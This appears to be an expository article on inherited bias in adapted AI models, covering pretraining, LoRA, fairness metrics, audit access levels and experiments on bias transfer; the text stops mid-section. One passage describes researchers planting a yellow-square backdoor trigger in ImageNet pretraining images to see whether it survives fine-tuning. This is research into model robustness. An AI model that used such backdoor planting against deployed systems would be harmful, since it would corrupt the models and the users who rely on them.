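# Inherited bias in adapted AI models, and how to audit it without the training data

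## Pretraining, adaptation and the meaning of inherited bias

Inherited bias is bias that a specialised AI model acquires from the general model it was built on. Most AI systems for a particular task, such as sorting job applications or ranking emergency patients by urgency, start from a general model that another organisation trained on a very large dataset. The developers then add a comparatively small amount of their own training. If the general model associates surgeons with men, the added training may remove that association or leave it in place. An outsider trying to find out which happened usually cannot examine the general model's training data, because the supplier has not published it.

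A *pretrained model* is trained on a large general dataset before anyone adapts it to a particular use. The examples used to adapt it are the *adaptation data*, and the result is the *adapted model*. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) named pretrained models of this kind "foundation models" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They pointed out that almost all leading language-processing systems of the time were adapted from a handful of these models, so a flaw in one could appear in many products.

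### How developers make a pretrained model

Current language models go through several stages of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes each stage for the team's largest model. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. This stage takes most of the computing and gives the model most of its knowledge. Mid-training continued this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents, reasoning and coding. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds at a task, merged them into one model, and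 used demonstrations to fix the remaining gaps.

Bias can enter at any of these stages, or earlier. The team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, and such text may carry biases from the models that help write it.

The K2 Team released its pretraining data, which is unusual. Many capable models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the weights (the numbers set by training), but as *K2-Horizon* notes, developers rarely release the data and decisions behind them. *Olmo 3* (2025) is another exception. Its developers published the actual mix of text for each stage of base training, including a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens. An inspector can search either model's data for the origin of a bias, which isn't possible with most other models because their data isn't public.

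### Ways of adapting it

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers that turn it into numerical features, and the last layer turns those features into an answer. The kind of retraining that takes the least compute changes only the last layer and freezes the rest. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) calls this "fixed-feature" transfer. The new last layer can weigh the old features differently but cannot change them. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network.

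Full fine-tuning of a large model is expensive, and each use then needs its own complete copy. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, avoids both problems. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it in the form of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, the adapter trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues could cut the trainable share to as little as 0.01 per cent. Anyone who has BA can subtract it to get the pretrained weights back, but the old biases may no longer be active in the adapted model, since BA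 may cancel them.

QLoRA is the same method, but it stores the frozen weights at lower numerical precision so that it can run on modest hardware. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used QLoRA to adapt Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, to rate the urgency of children's emergency visits. The adaptation data were 245 expert-curated case descriptions and 117,247 machine-written ones with nurse-assigned urgency labels.

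Continued pretraining is much larger in scale. It trains the model further on next-token prediction, but with text from a new domain or language. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training an existing model on about 1.27 trillion more tokens: 974 billion of broad English and Indic text, 195 billion of higher-quality text and 100 billion of long documents. That is about a twelfth of the pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model. "Adaptation" can therefore involve anything from a hundred thousand short cases to more than a trillion tokens, so a finding about whether it removes bias means little unless the amount of training data is given.

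Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The person adapting the model writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model applies them to each new input. Because the weights stay fixed, researchers can attribute any change in bias to the prompt. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) use this advantage in *Bias after Prompting*.

### Two forms of bias

Experiments on inherited bias mostly study either spurious correlations or underrepresentation. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) studies both. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a group attribute and the answer that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. If most of the training photographs labelled "bags under the eyes" show women, a classifier may learn to use gender as a clue and report eye bags on women who have none. *Underrepresentation*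 means that the data contain too few examples of some group for the model to do well on it. Most images in ImageNet and COCO, two standard image collections, come from the Global North, so a model trained on them may fail to recognise the same kinds of household objects photographed elsewhere.

Both definitions are statistical. Whether a difference is also unfair depends on how the model is used, and sometimes on facts about the task that no formula contains.

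### Intrinsic and downstream bias

*Intrinsic bias* is bias measured in the pretrained model itself. *Downstream bias* is bias in how the adapted model performs its task. Bommasani and colleagues similarly describe intrinsic biases as latent properties of the pretrained model, which lead to harm only once somebody adapts and applies the model. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) gives the example of a model trained on little African American English. The model may serve Black users badly when it has to process text in that dialect, but the same gap may do no harm if its task is to describe plants.

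If intrinsic bias predicted downstream bias, a supplier could test a model once for all its uses. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does for word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which older systems represent words. They measured intrinsic bias by checking, for example, whether male words lie closer to career words than female words do. For downstream bias, they compared error rates between groups in two tasks, detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They deliberately raised and lowered the bias of the embeddings, retrained the systems and checked whether the two measures moved together. They did in a handful of conditions, but most showed no correlation or a negative one.

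Later work found similar inconsistency in newer models. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 language models and concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic measures do not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for noise and mismatched tests. The results seem to depend partly on the choice of measure. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) tested five models and found that some intrinsic measures tracked downstream bias strongly and others much less. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore used the same measure before and after prompting. The measure is how much more often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains a male pronoun than when it contains a female one. They state that even a strong correlation on such a measure does not establish cause.

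### What makes a bias inherited

A causal definition needs a comparison. A bias of an adapted model is inherited to the extent that it would be absent or smaller had the same adaptation started from a different pretrained model. In symbols:

inherited bias = b(adapt(P, D)) − b(adapt(P′, D))

Here P is the pretrained model being studied, P′ is the pretrained model it is compared with, D is the adaptation data, "adapt" is the training procedure, and b is a measure of downstream bias.

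An invented example shows why finding bias in both a pretrained model and its adapted version does not establish that the bias was inherited. A recruitment firm adapts pretrained model P on 20,000 of its own past decisions, to pick out qualified applicants for engineering posts. The adapted model recognises 80 per cent of the qualified men and 60 per cent of the qualified women. An auditor then tests P itself and finds that it rates "he is an engineer" as likelier than "she is an engineer". To check whether the hiring tool's bias came from P, the firm repeats the adaptation, with the same decisions and settings, from pretrained model Q, which has no such preference. If the new tool also recognises 80 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women, the choice of P over Q did not cause the gap, and the firm's past decisions are the likely source. If the figures are instead 80 and 76 per cent,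 16 of the 20 points came from using P rather than Q. The auditor's original findings are equally consistent with both results.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that the same cultural associations between pronouns and occupations are likely to pervade both a pretraining corpus such as Wikipedia and a fine-tuning set of online biographies. If so, bias will appear before and after adaptation whether or not the adapted model inherited any from the pretrained one.

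The answer also depends on the choice of P′. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained one model to classify gender and three "control" models to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces, then fine-tuned all four in the same way. This comparison shows whether a heavily gendered starting point is worse than a milder one. Salman and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch on the target data alone. They looked for biases that were present in the pretrained model and after transfer, but absent from the model trained from scratch. This isolates the contribution of pretraining as a whole. But Wang and Russakovsky found that when adaptation data are scarce, a model trained from scratch is also much less accurate, so the two models differ in more than bias.

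Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, offered an early formal statement of the problem. "Catastrophic inheritance" is their name for the harmful effects on a downstream task of weaknesses that a large model has acquired from biased pretraining data:

CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down)

The inner function f takes the pretraining data D_up, the model M and the pretraining algorithm A_up, and yields the pretrained model. The outer function g takes that model, the downstream data D_down and the adaptation algorithm A_down, and yields the harm. "Bias" here includes duplicated, mislabelled and toxic material as well as social stereotypes. The formula rightly makes the harm depend on the adaptation as well as on the pretrained model, but it does not separate inherited harm from harm that came entirely from D_down. To isolate the inherited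 part, one must change D_up, hold everything else fixed and compare the values of g.

### Measuring the bias

For a classifier, the usual measures compare error rates between groups. Steed and colleagues had a model predict occupations from online biographies. The true positive rate for an occupation is the share of its actual members whom the model classifies correctly, and their measure is a ratio:

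TPR ratio = TPR(she/her) ÷ TPR(he/him)

A value of 1 means equal treatment. In the experiment, the model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she", which gives a ratio of about 0.77.

The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that the model wrongly marks as positive. Wang and Russakovsky use the difference:

FPR difference = FPR(women) − FPR(men)

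If a classifier wrongly detects eye bags in 12 per cent of women without them and 5 per cent of men without them (invented figures), its false positive rates differ by 7 percentage points. Calculating both rates requires ground-truth labels, which can themselves be biased.

For intrinsic bias in language models a common test is *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a set of 1,508 sentence pairs about stereotypes in the United States. The two sentences of a pair differ only in the words that identify the group. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) gives the score as a percentage:

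stereotype score = 100 × (pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability score) ÷ (all pairs)

A model with no overall preference would score about 50. Researchers differ on how to compute the probability. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) scores only the words that differ, because of doubts about the calibration of the original method.

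A *paired test* needs neither true labels nor probabilities. The tester gives the same model two inputs that differ only in a group attribute and compares the outputs. Aljohani and colleagues took case i, recorded the model's urgency rating ŷ(i,0), added one phrase j, such as a need for an interpreter, and recorded the rating again:

Δ(i,j) = ŷ(i,j) − ŷ(i,0)

On their scale, 1 is most urgent and 5 is least, so a positive Δ means the added phrase made the patient seem less urgent. The *shift rate* is the share of pairs in which Δ is not zero. They report the mean of Δ, which gives the direction, and also the mean absolute shift, because shifts of +1 and −1 cancel out in the mean. Some changes are legitimate because an added phrase may bear on how ill the patient is.

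Language models also change their answers for no reason at all, because developers usually run them with some randomness. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical system ten times on each of sixteen unchanged cases. Its yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of the comparisons between runs. They also worked out what this does to a paired test. If the model chooses "yes" with probability p for one group and q for the other, then

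expected rate of changed answers = ½ × (2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)) + (q − p)²

Only the last term comes from the group attribute. The terms before it give the average rate at which the model changes its answer when the same input is repeated. With p at 0.40 and q at 0.50, a serious disparity, that rate is 0.49 and the disparity adds only 0.01. A tester who only counts changed answers will miss the disparity. Counting how many answers change in each direction is a better test, though opposite effects in different cases can still cancel.

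### What an inspector can see

These measures require different kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the following kinds, the last of which it calls "outside-the-box" access.

| Access | What the inspector gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets, paired tests, hand-made attacks |
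| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information, such as output probabilities | Probability-based scores and attacks |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Study of internal mechanisms, gradient-based attacks, retraining experiments |
| Development records | Training data, documentation, code, internal test results | Checks on the data and on the developer's methods |

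Access to development records is separate from white-box access, rather than a higher level of it. An inspector may have the records but be unable to run the model, or have the weights but none of the training data. The comparison that defines inheritance requires a second pretrained model, the adaptation data and the means to train.

### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether the pretrained model or the adaptation data determines the final bias. Steed and colleagues use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that biases pass from one model to the next. Bommasani and colleagues expected the pretrained model to determine much of the harm, since it provides most of the adapted model's abilities and adaptation usually involves little further training. Others think new training overwrites what the model learned before. Wang and Russakovsky remark that people on both sides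 tend to find the answer obvious, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, still describes the source and impact of these biases as poorly understood.

The other dispute is over whether inspectors can find a bias and trace its source by testing outputs alone, or also need access to the model's internals or development records.

The adapter, such as a hospital or a recruitment firm, has the most direct interest in the first question. If its own data determine the bias, it can repair the model by changing them, and it has little excuse not to. If the pretrained model determines the bias, the adapter must find another model or persuade the supplier to act. The supplier has the opposite incentives, and it also cares about the second question because internals and training data are what it most wants to keep private. An inspector has to know which company's work to examine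 and what to ask it for.

People whom the model misjudges suffer the same harm whatever its source. But Bommasani and colleagues argue that assigning legal and ethical responsibility depends on tracing that source, and that redress requires complaints to reach the supplier. Someone whom a hiring tool has wrongly rejected can rarely trace the source alone. They usually see only their own result and can't compare it with another applicant's.

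## The view that bias survives adaptation

Researchers who think the pretrained model determines the final bias argue that training can only correct mistakes that its examples expose. Salman and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants to classify animals but has few photographs. The engineer removes the spurious correlations from this small set and checks that it covers every relevant group. A model trained on it from scratch would be too inaccurate, so the engineer adapts a pretrained one and expects the clean data to produce an unbiased model. These researchers think the engineer is wrong, because unbiased adaptation data may do nothing about a bias already in the weights.

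Sivakumar and colleagues therefore call fairer pretrained models the most direct solution, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also recommends reducing bias before adaptation.

### Why training can leave a bias untouched

Salman and colleagues make the argument with a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. For one training example, the model's estimate and the gradient of its error are

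p = σ(w · x)

gradient = (p − y) x

Here x is the example's list of features, y is its correct label (1 or 0), w is the list of weights, and σ converts the total score into a probability p that the label is 1. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. The gradient is a multiple of x, so if a feature is zero in every adaptation example, its weight never changes.

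Suppose a model labels pictures as dogs (1) or cats (0). Its first feature is +1 for a dog-like face and −1 for a cat-like one, and its second is 1 if a person is in the picture and 0 otherwise. The pretraining photographs mostly showed dogs with their owners, so the pretrained weights are (1, 3). A cat beside its owner has features (−1, 1) and scores −1 + 3 = 2, which gives an 88 per cent probability of "dog".

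The adaptation photographs contain no people. A dog is (1, 0) and a cat is (−1, 0). For the dog, the model gives p = 0.73, so the gradient is (−0.27, 0). For the cat, p = 0.27 and the gradient is the same. Both examples therefore raise the first weight and leave the second unchanged. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the weights are about (2.42, 3). The model classifies every adaptation photograph correctly, but it still gives the cat beside its owner a 64 per cent chance of being a dog. Much longer training would raise the first weight above 3 and correct that answer, but a person in the picture would still add 3 to the score.

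Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With a decay of 0.01 and the same learning rate, each step multiplies the second weight by 0.9999. After 1,000 steps the weight has fallen only from 3 to about 2.71, and halving it would take about 6,900 steps.

Adaptation data have a much larger effect when the feature appears equally often with each label. If the engineer adds a dog with a person, (1, 1), and a cat with a person, (−1, 1), the original model is nearly right about the dog (an error of −0.02) and badly wrong about the cat (an error of 0.88). Together, the two errors lower the second weight, and they cancel only when it reaches zero. So the argument concerns features that the adaptation data leave out, and it does not imply that a bias is permanent.

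Training on a small dataset can leave much of a pretrained model unchanged. For example, a linear model that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 weights. Training it on 970 photographs can move those weights in at most 970 independent directions. Without weight decay, the weights do not change from their pretrained values in any of the remaining directions.

Real networks are not linear. Their features share layers, so training on pictures without people may still change how the network represents people. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, study a somewhat more realistic network, in which the weight on each feature is the product of two trained numbers and every feature appears in the adaptation data. They show that fine-tuning then tends toward solutions that reuse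 features the pretrained model already relied on. Under their idealised conditions, giving weight to a new feature carries a penalty, while an inherited feature carries none as long as its weight keeps its original sign.

This preference usually helps, because the model needs fewer examples to learn a related task. But it can also preserve features irrelevant to the new task. Declèves and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable stopping point, training finds all the relevant features and adds no irrelevant ones, but irrelevant features from pretraining may remain. The weights on these leftover features can still change greatly in size. The proof assumes random, independent features, which photographs and sentences don't have.

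### Experiments on image models

In 2022 Salman and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-18, a small image network. They borrowed a technique from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker hides a trigger in the training data. They pasted a yellow square onto some of ImageNet's dog photographs and left the labels unchanged, so that the network would learn to connect the square with dogs. Then they adapted the network to other classification tasks, using data with no yellow squares, and measured how often adding a square spoiled a correct answer:

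attack success rate = Pr[C(T(x)) ≠ y, given that C(x) = y]

C is the adapted classifier, T(x) is image x with the square added, and y is the correct label. A square might confuse any classifier, so the same test on networks pretrained on unaltered ImageNet served as a control.

Retraining only the last layer left the networks that had seen the square in pretraining consistently more sensitive to it than those that had not. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but did not remove it. Pasting the square onto more pictures made the pretrained network more sensitive, but this had no clear relation to the adapted network's sensitivity. A supplier who measured the strength of this bias before release could not have predicted how much of it customers' networks would inherit.

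Salman and colleagues next tried to remove the bias by adding yellow squares at random across all classes of the adaptation data. This worked with full fine-tuning, but did not fully remove the bias when only the last layer could change. Wang and Russakovsky's reply focuses on the frozen layers. When Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with full fine-tuning on other network designs, the square affected all of them less than it affected ResNet-18. Their evidence that a planted square survives full fine-tuning therefore comes mainly from one small network.

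They also tested more natural correlations than yellow squares. In one experiment, they pretrained a cat-and-dog classifier on COCO photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but not the cats. They then fine-tuned it on photographs of 485 cats and 485 dogs without people. As in the linear example, the adapted model remained highly sensitive to people, and this time the effect also persisted under full fine-tuning. A control model pretrained on photographs without people was slightly sensitive to them too, perhaps because of other objects in the pictures.

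The result of their experiment on faces is harder to explain by missing examples. They pretrained two models to tell old faces from young ones, using photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The biased pretraining set had 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The control set had 2,500 of each. They then adapted both models on three new sets of 10,000 faces, which were 0, 20 and 50 per cent men. Each set had as many old as young faces within each gender. The model with the biased pretraining was more sensitive to gender than the control after adaptation on each set, whether they fine-tuned only the last layer or the whole model.

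The linear formula suggests one reason why the balanced examples in the half-and-half set might not correct the bias as expected, although Salman and colleagues did not test it. Training adjusts weights in response to errors, and a model that already classifies its training examples correctly makes very few. With weights of (8, 3) in the cat-and-dog example, the model would be almost certain about all four kinds of photograph, and the combined error lowering the second weight would be less than a hundredth of what it was at (1, 3). The bias would then show up in unclear cases. Given a blurred animal beside a person, with features (0, 1), the model would still assign a 95 per cent probability to "dog".

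The face experiment varied only the pretraining data, which is the control needed to show that bias is inherited. But its scale is unrealistic, because the pretraining set was no larger than the adaptation set, whereas commercial models are pretrained on vastly more data.

For their last test, Salman and colleagues used features that an ordinary ImageNet model already associates with particular classes, instead of planting their own. These included a chain-link pattern, associated with fences, and a round yellow shape, associated with tennis balls. They overlaid the features on test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, none of which is a fence or a tennis ball. Models adapted from ImageNet shifted their answers heavily towards particular classes, even after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, while models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not.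 So even a large adaptation set may not correct a bias if it never includes the feature involved. But these overlays are rare in use, while a social attribute such as gender or age is likely to appear in most adaptation data about people.

In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) looked for gender associations inside six widely used image models. They measured how similar a model's features were for pairs of image groups, such as cars alone and cars with a woman. They then ranked the pairs by similarity before and after fine-tuning and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means fine-tuning left the order unchanged, and a correlation near 0 means the old order does not help predict the new one.

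| Model | Pretraining data | Score after fine-tuning on COCO | Score after fine-tuning on Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet, 1 million labelled images | 0.067 | 0.343 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet, 1 million labelled images | 0.867 | 0.545 |
| BiT-M | Full ImageNet, 20 million labelled images | 0.800 | 0.748 |
| CLIP | 400 million images with text from the web | 0.867 | 0.650 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet, 1 million images without labels | 0.817 | 0.671 |
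| MoCo | ImageNet, 1 million images without labels | 0.367 | 0.266 |

Most of the models kept much of their old order after fine-tuning on COCO. Five of the six kept less after training on Open Images, which is far larger. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that the choice of pretrained model matters most when the adaptation data are limited. The two columns are not strictly comparable because their test images differed.

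Their results also include biases that fine-tuning seems to have added. ResNet50 and SimCLR showed no statistically clear tendency to place men closer to cars and women closer to fashion items before fine-tuning on Open Images, but both showed one afterwards. Similar features also need not produce biased answers. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent relation between the biases of CLIP models and those of the systems built on them.

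A medical example from October 2026 shows persistence inside a model, with the same gap between features and answers. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a model pretrained on ImageNet. They found one attention head, a component that sets how much each part of an image counts, that focused on text in the corner of chest X-rays in 123 of 200 images. After they fine-tuned every layer on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of those 123. They suggest the text remained useful during training because it reveals the hospital, and hospitals differ in how common a disease is. Their fine-tuning was also gentle, with smaller steps in the layers nearer the input.

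Yet when they disabled that head in a separate X-ray classifier, the diagnosis changed in 4.9 per cent of the affected images and 5.2 per cent of the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute this to other components that carry the same information, but the classifier could equally be making little use of the text. Either way, they found that an attention pattern survived fine-tuning but did not show that it biases diagnoses.

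### Prompted language models

Most earlier studies examined fine-tuned language models and found little relation between intrinsic and downstream bias. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple (2024) studied prompting instead in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*. They tested Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. All had already been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests.

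Mackraz and colleagues tested coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was". In half of the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person. The intrinsic test measured which occupation the model favoured when it continued a text. The prompted test put the same sentence into a multiple-choice question, with either no worked examples or three. For each of 40 occupations, they compared the model's choices when the pronoun was male with its choices when it was female, and then correlated the intrinsic and prompted figures.

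The correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models. It stayed at 0.92 or higher when the prompt included an instruction to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. In the 2025 follow-up, Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 20 to 100 worked examples, including sets in which every clear answer went against the stereotype, and the correlation never fell below 0.90.

Results for other kinds of bias varied more. On questions from the BBQ benchmark, where a model may rely on a stereotype to decide who did something, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality, all from a single model. The age correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares only two groups, old and not old, over five runs. With two groups, a correlation near 1 shows little more than that the same group did worse in both tests.

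A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way in similar proportions, even if the size of the bias has changed. If a prompt cut every occupation's bias by nine tenths, the correlation would be exactly 1. Similarly, prompting Llama 3 70B without examples reduced its average bias from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points, while the correlation was 0.94. In Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 27.7 to 7.3 on unambiguous sentences, which contain the answer, but rose slightly from 46.0 to 48.7 on ambiguous ones, which do not.

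The same distinction matters for attempts to remove bias by prompting. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several published methods. Asking Llama 3 8B to explain possible stereotypes or to reconsider its answer slightly increased the average bias. Two methods did better. The "causality-based" method asks a question with neutral placeholders in place of its terms, then asks it again with the original terms. The other begins the prompt by reversing a stereotype, such as by saying that all members of a mostly female occupation are men. The table gives the average bias in percentage points, with the correlation in brackets.

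| Model | No debiasing | Causality-based | Reversed stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 (0.98) | 5.7 (0.69) | 18.1 (−0.62) |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9 (0.94) | 6.0 (0.88) | 29.0 (−0.80) |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2 (0.97) | 18.0 (0.93) | 15.5 (0.87) |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8 (0.98) | 16.4 (0.95) | 15.9 (−0.56) |

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no method consistently stops bias transfer, which is correct by their measure. But the causality-based prompts reduced the average bias in all four models, and that matters more to the people affected than whether the remaining bias follows the old pattern. These prompts also lowered Falcon's accuracy from 93 to 77 per cent. Reversed stereotypes turned Llama 3 70B's bias in the opposite direction and made it nearly three times as large. Mistral's starting figure is doubtful because its published results without debiasing match those of Llama 3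 8B in all eight columns, probably through a copying error.

These studies are good evidence that a model's stereotypes persist when it is adapted only by prompting. A prompted model is the same network with a different input, so it would be surprising if its associations had vanished. The studies are weaker evidence about fine-tuning, which changes the weights where the associations are stored. Sivakumar and colleagues also describe prompting and fine-tuning as distinct methods.

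### Evidence from instruction tuning

Instruction tuning does change the weights, so it is a better test. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the intrinsic bias of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B before and after instruction tuning. Across occupations, the two sets of bias scores had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that overall bias changes little after early pretraining.

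Sivakumar and colleagues did not compare these correlations with any between an adapted model and an unrelated pretrained model. All the models they tested lean towards the same occupational stereotypes, which match the shares of men and women in American jobs. The instruction-tuned Falcon might therefore correlate strongly with the original Mistral, from which it inherited nothing. If that correlation were 0.95, a correlation of 0.98 within one family would be weak evidence of inheritance.

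In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter to make a language model less likely to produce stereotyped sentences, while preserving its preference for counter-stereotyped ones and its behaviour on unrelated text. They trained the adapter on the original versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, then added it to the instruction-tuned versions without further training.

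The StereoSet test, like CrowS-Pairs, gives a score of 50 per cent to a model with no overall preference. The borrowed adapters lowered the StereoSet score of the instruction-tuned Mistral from 65.2 to 53.6 and that of the instruction-tuned Llama from 66.0 to 50.8. Adapters trained directly on these models brought the scores to 49.2 and 48.4. The borrowed adapters had almost no effect on Mistral's general language ability and a small effect on Llama's.

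Liu and colleagues infer that bias becomes fixed during pretraining and that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify it. The experiment supports a narrower claim. If W₀ stands for the original weights, Δ for the changes made by instruction tuning and BA for the adapter, they tested

W₀ + Δ + BA

The success of this combination shows that instruction tuning left the relevant parts of the network similar enough for the same correction to work. It does not show where the bias came from, because an adapter that makes stereotyped sentences less likely might also offset stereotypes that instruction tuning added.

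They also predict that models fine-tuned from an unbiased original will be "essentially unbiased". Testing that would require instruction-tuning a model that starts from the corrected weights, W₀ + BA, since the changes from the new training might bring the bias back. Liu and colleagues added their correction only after instruction tuning, so their results don't rule this out.

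## The view that the adaptation data decides

Researchers on the other side of the dispute argue that a pretrained model has features for many things, including gender, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones help predict the labels in the new data. The adapted model will come to use gender if it helps, even if the pretrained model did not, while training will weaken the gender features if they lead to errors. On this view, the adapter's data could make a model biased even if it was perfectly fair when the supplier handed it over.

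Wang and Russakovsky add that an adapter can inspect and change a few thousand examples with far less work than it would take to change a pretraining set. The adapter also has a better idea than the supplier of which errors would harm people in its application.

### Testing the bias transfer hypothesis

The strong form of the bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes from pretraining pass into the model's behaviour on a task after fine-tuning. A weaker form is that the pretrained model determines most of the downstream harm. Steed and colleagues tested both in 2022 on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights.

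They used two tasks. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from their online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies. They removed the pronouns, so any effect of gender had to come through other words, such as "mother". The second was to detect toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The downstream bias in this task was a higher false positive rate for harmless comments that mention one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay".

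They also measured each bias upstream, in the pretrained model. For occupations, they compared how likely the model found "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". For identity terms, they had the model complete sentences about people of each group and scored how negative the suggested words were. Then they intervened in four ways:

- They replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, so that the model learned only from the adaptation data.
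- They added random noise to the pretrained model's word embeddings.
- They applied SentDebias, a method that finds the directions in the embeddings associated with a bias and subtracts them.
- They changed the adaptation data, by balancing the pronouns within each occupation or by deleting comments that mention identity terms.

Removing pretraining is the most direct test, because it compares RoBERTa with a model that cannot have inherited bias from pretraining. Across the 28 occupations, the disparities with and without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93, and Steed and colleagues report that their overall size changed very little. Accuracy was 80.4 per cent without pretraining and 86.3 per cent with it. The debiasing method SentDebias reduced the upstream bias as intended but barely changed the downstream bias. Even at 50 times the normal strength, the treated model's disparities had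 a correlation of 0.96 with the untreated model's.

The toxicity results are less clear. The correlation between bias with pretraining and bias without it was 0.64, and removing pretraining or adding noise reduced the median bias modestly. The largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. But the model without pretraining is a poor comparison because it was only 67.4 per cent accurate, compared with 94.3 per cent for the pretrained model.

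Upstream and downstream bias were still correlated in ordinary RoBERTa, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected that the same cultural patterns in both sets of training data caused this, and checked with a regression:

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of she/her biographies + other controls

The share of she/her biographies in an occupation (β₂) mattered more than upstream bias (β₁), the opposite of what we would expect if the pretrained model decided. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with a 6.5 per cent higher TPR ratio, enough to raise the surgeons' ratio from 0.77 to 0.82. A fall of 0.3 in the upstream gap in log-likelihood, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a rise of only 0.5 per cent. In unmodified RoBERTa, upstream bias explained 3 per cent of the variation in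 the TPR ratio, and adding the share of she/her biographies raised this to 50 per cent.

For toxicity, a rise of one standard deviation in negative sentiment towards a group was associated with a 3.7 per cent higher false positive rate. A 10-point rise in the share of the group's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3 per cent higher rate. These figures pool all the altered versions of the pretrained model. In unmodified RoBERTa, the two effects were nearly equal, at about 6 and 6.5 per cent, so the claim that the adaptation data dominate rests mainly on the biographies.

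### When changing the data did not help

If the share of she/her biographies drives the bias, balancing the pronouns should reduce it. Steed and colleagues removed biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had equal numbers of both. The disparities barely changed, and their correlation with the original disparities was 0.94.

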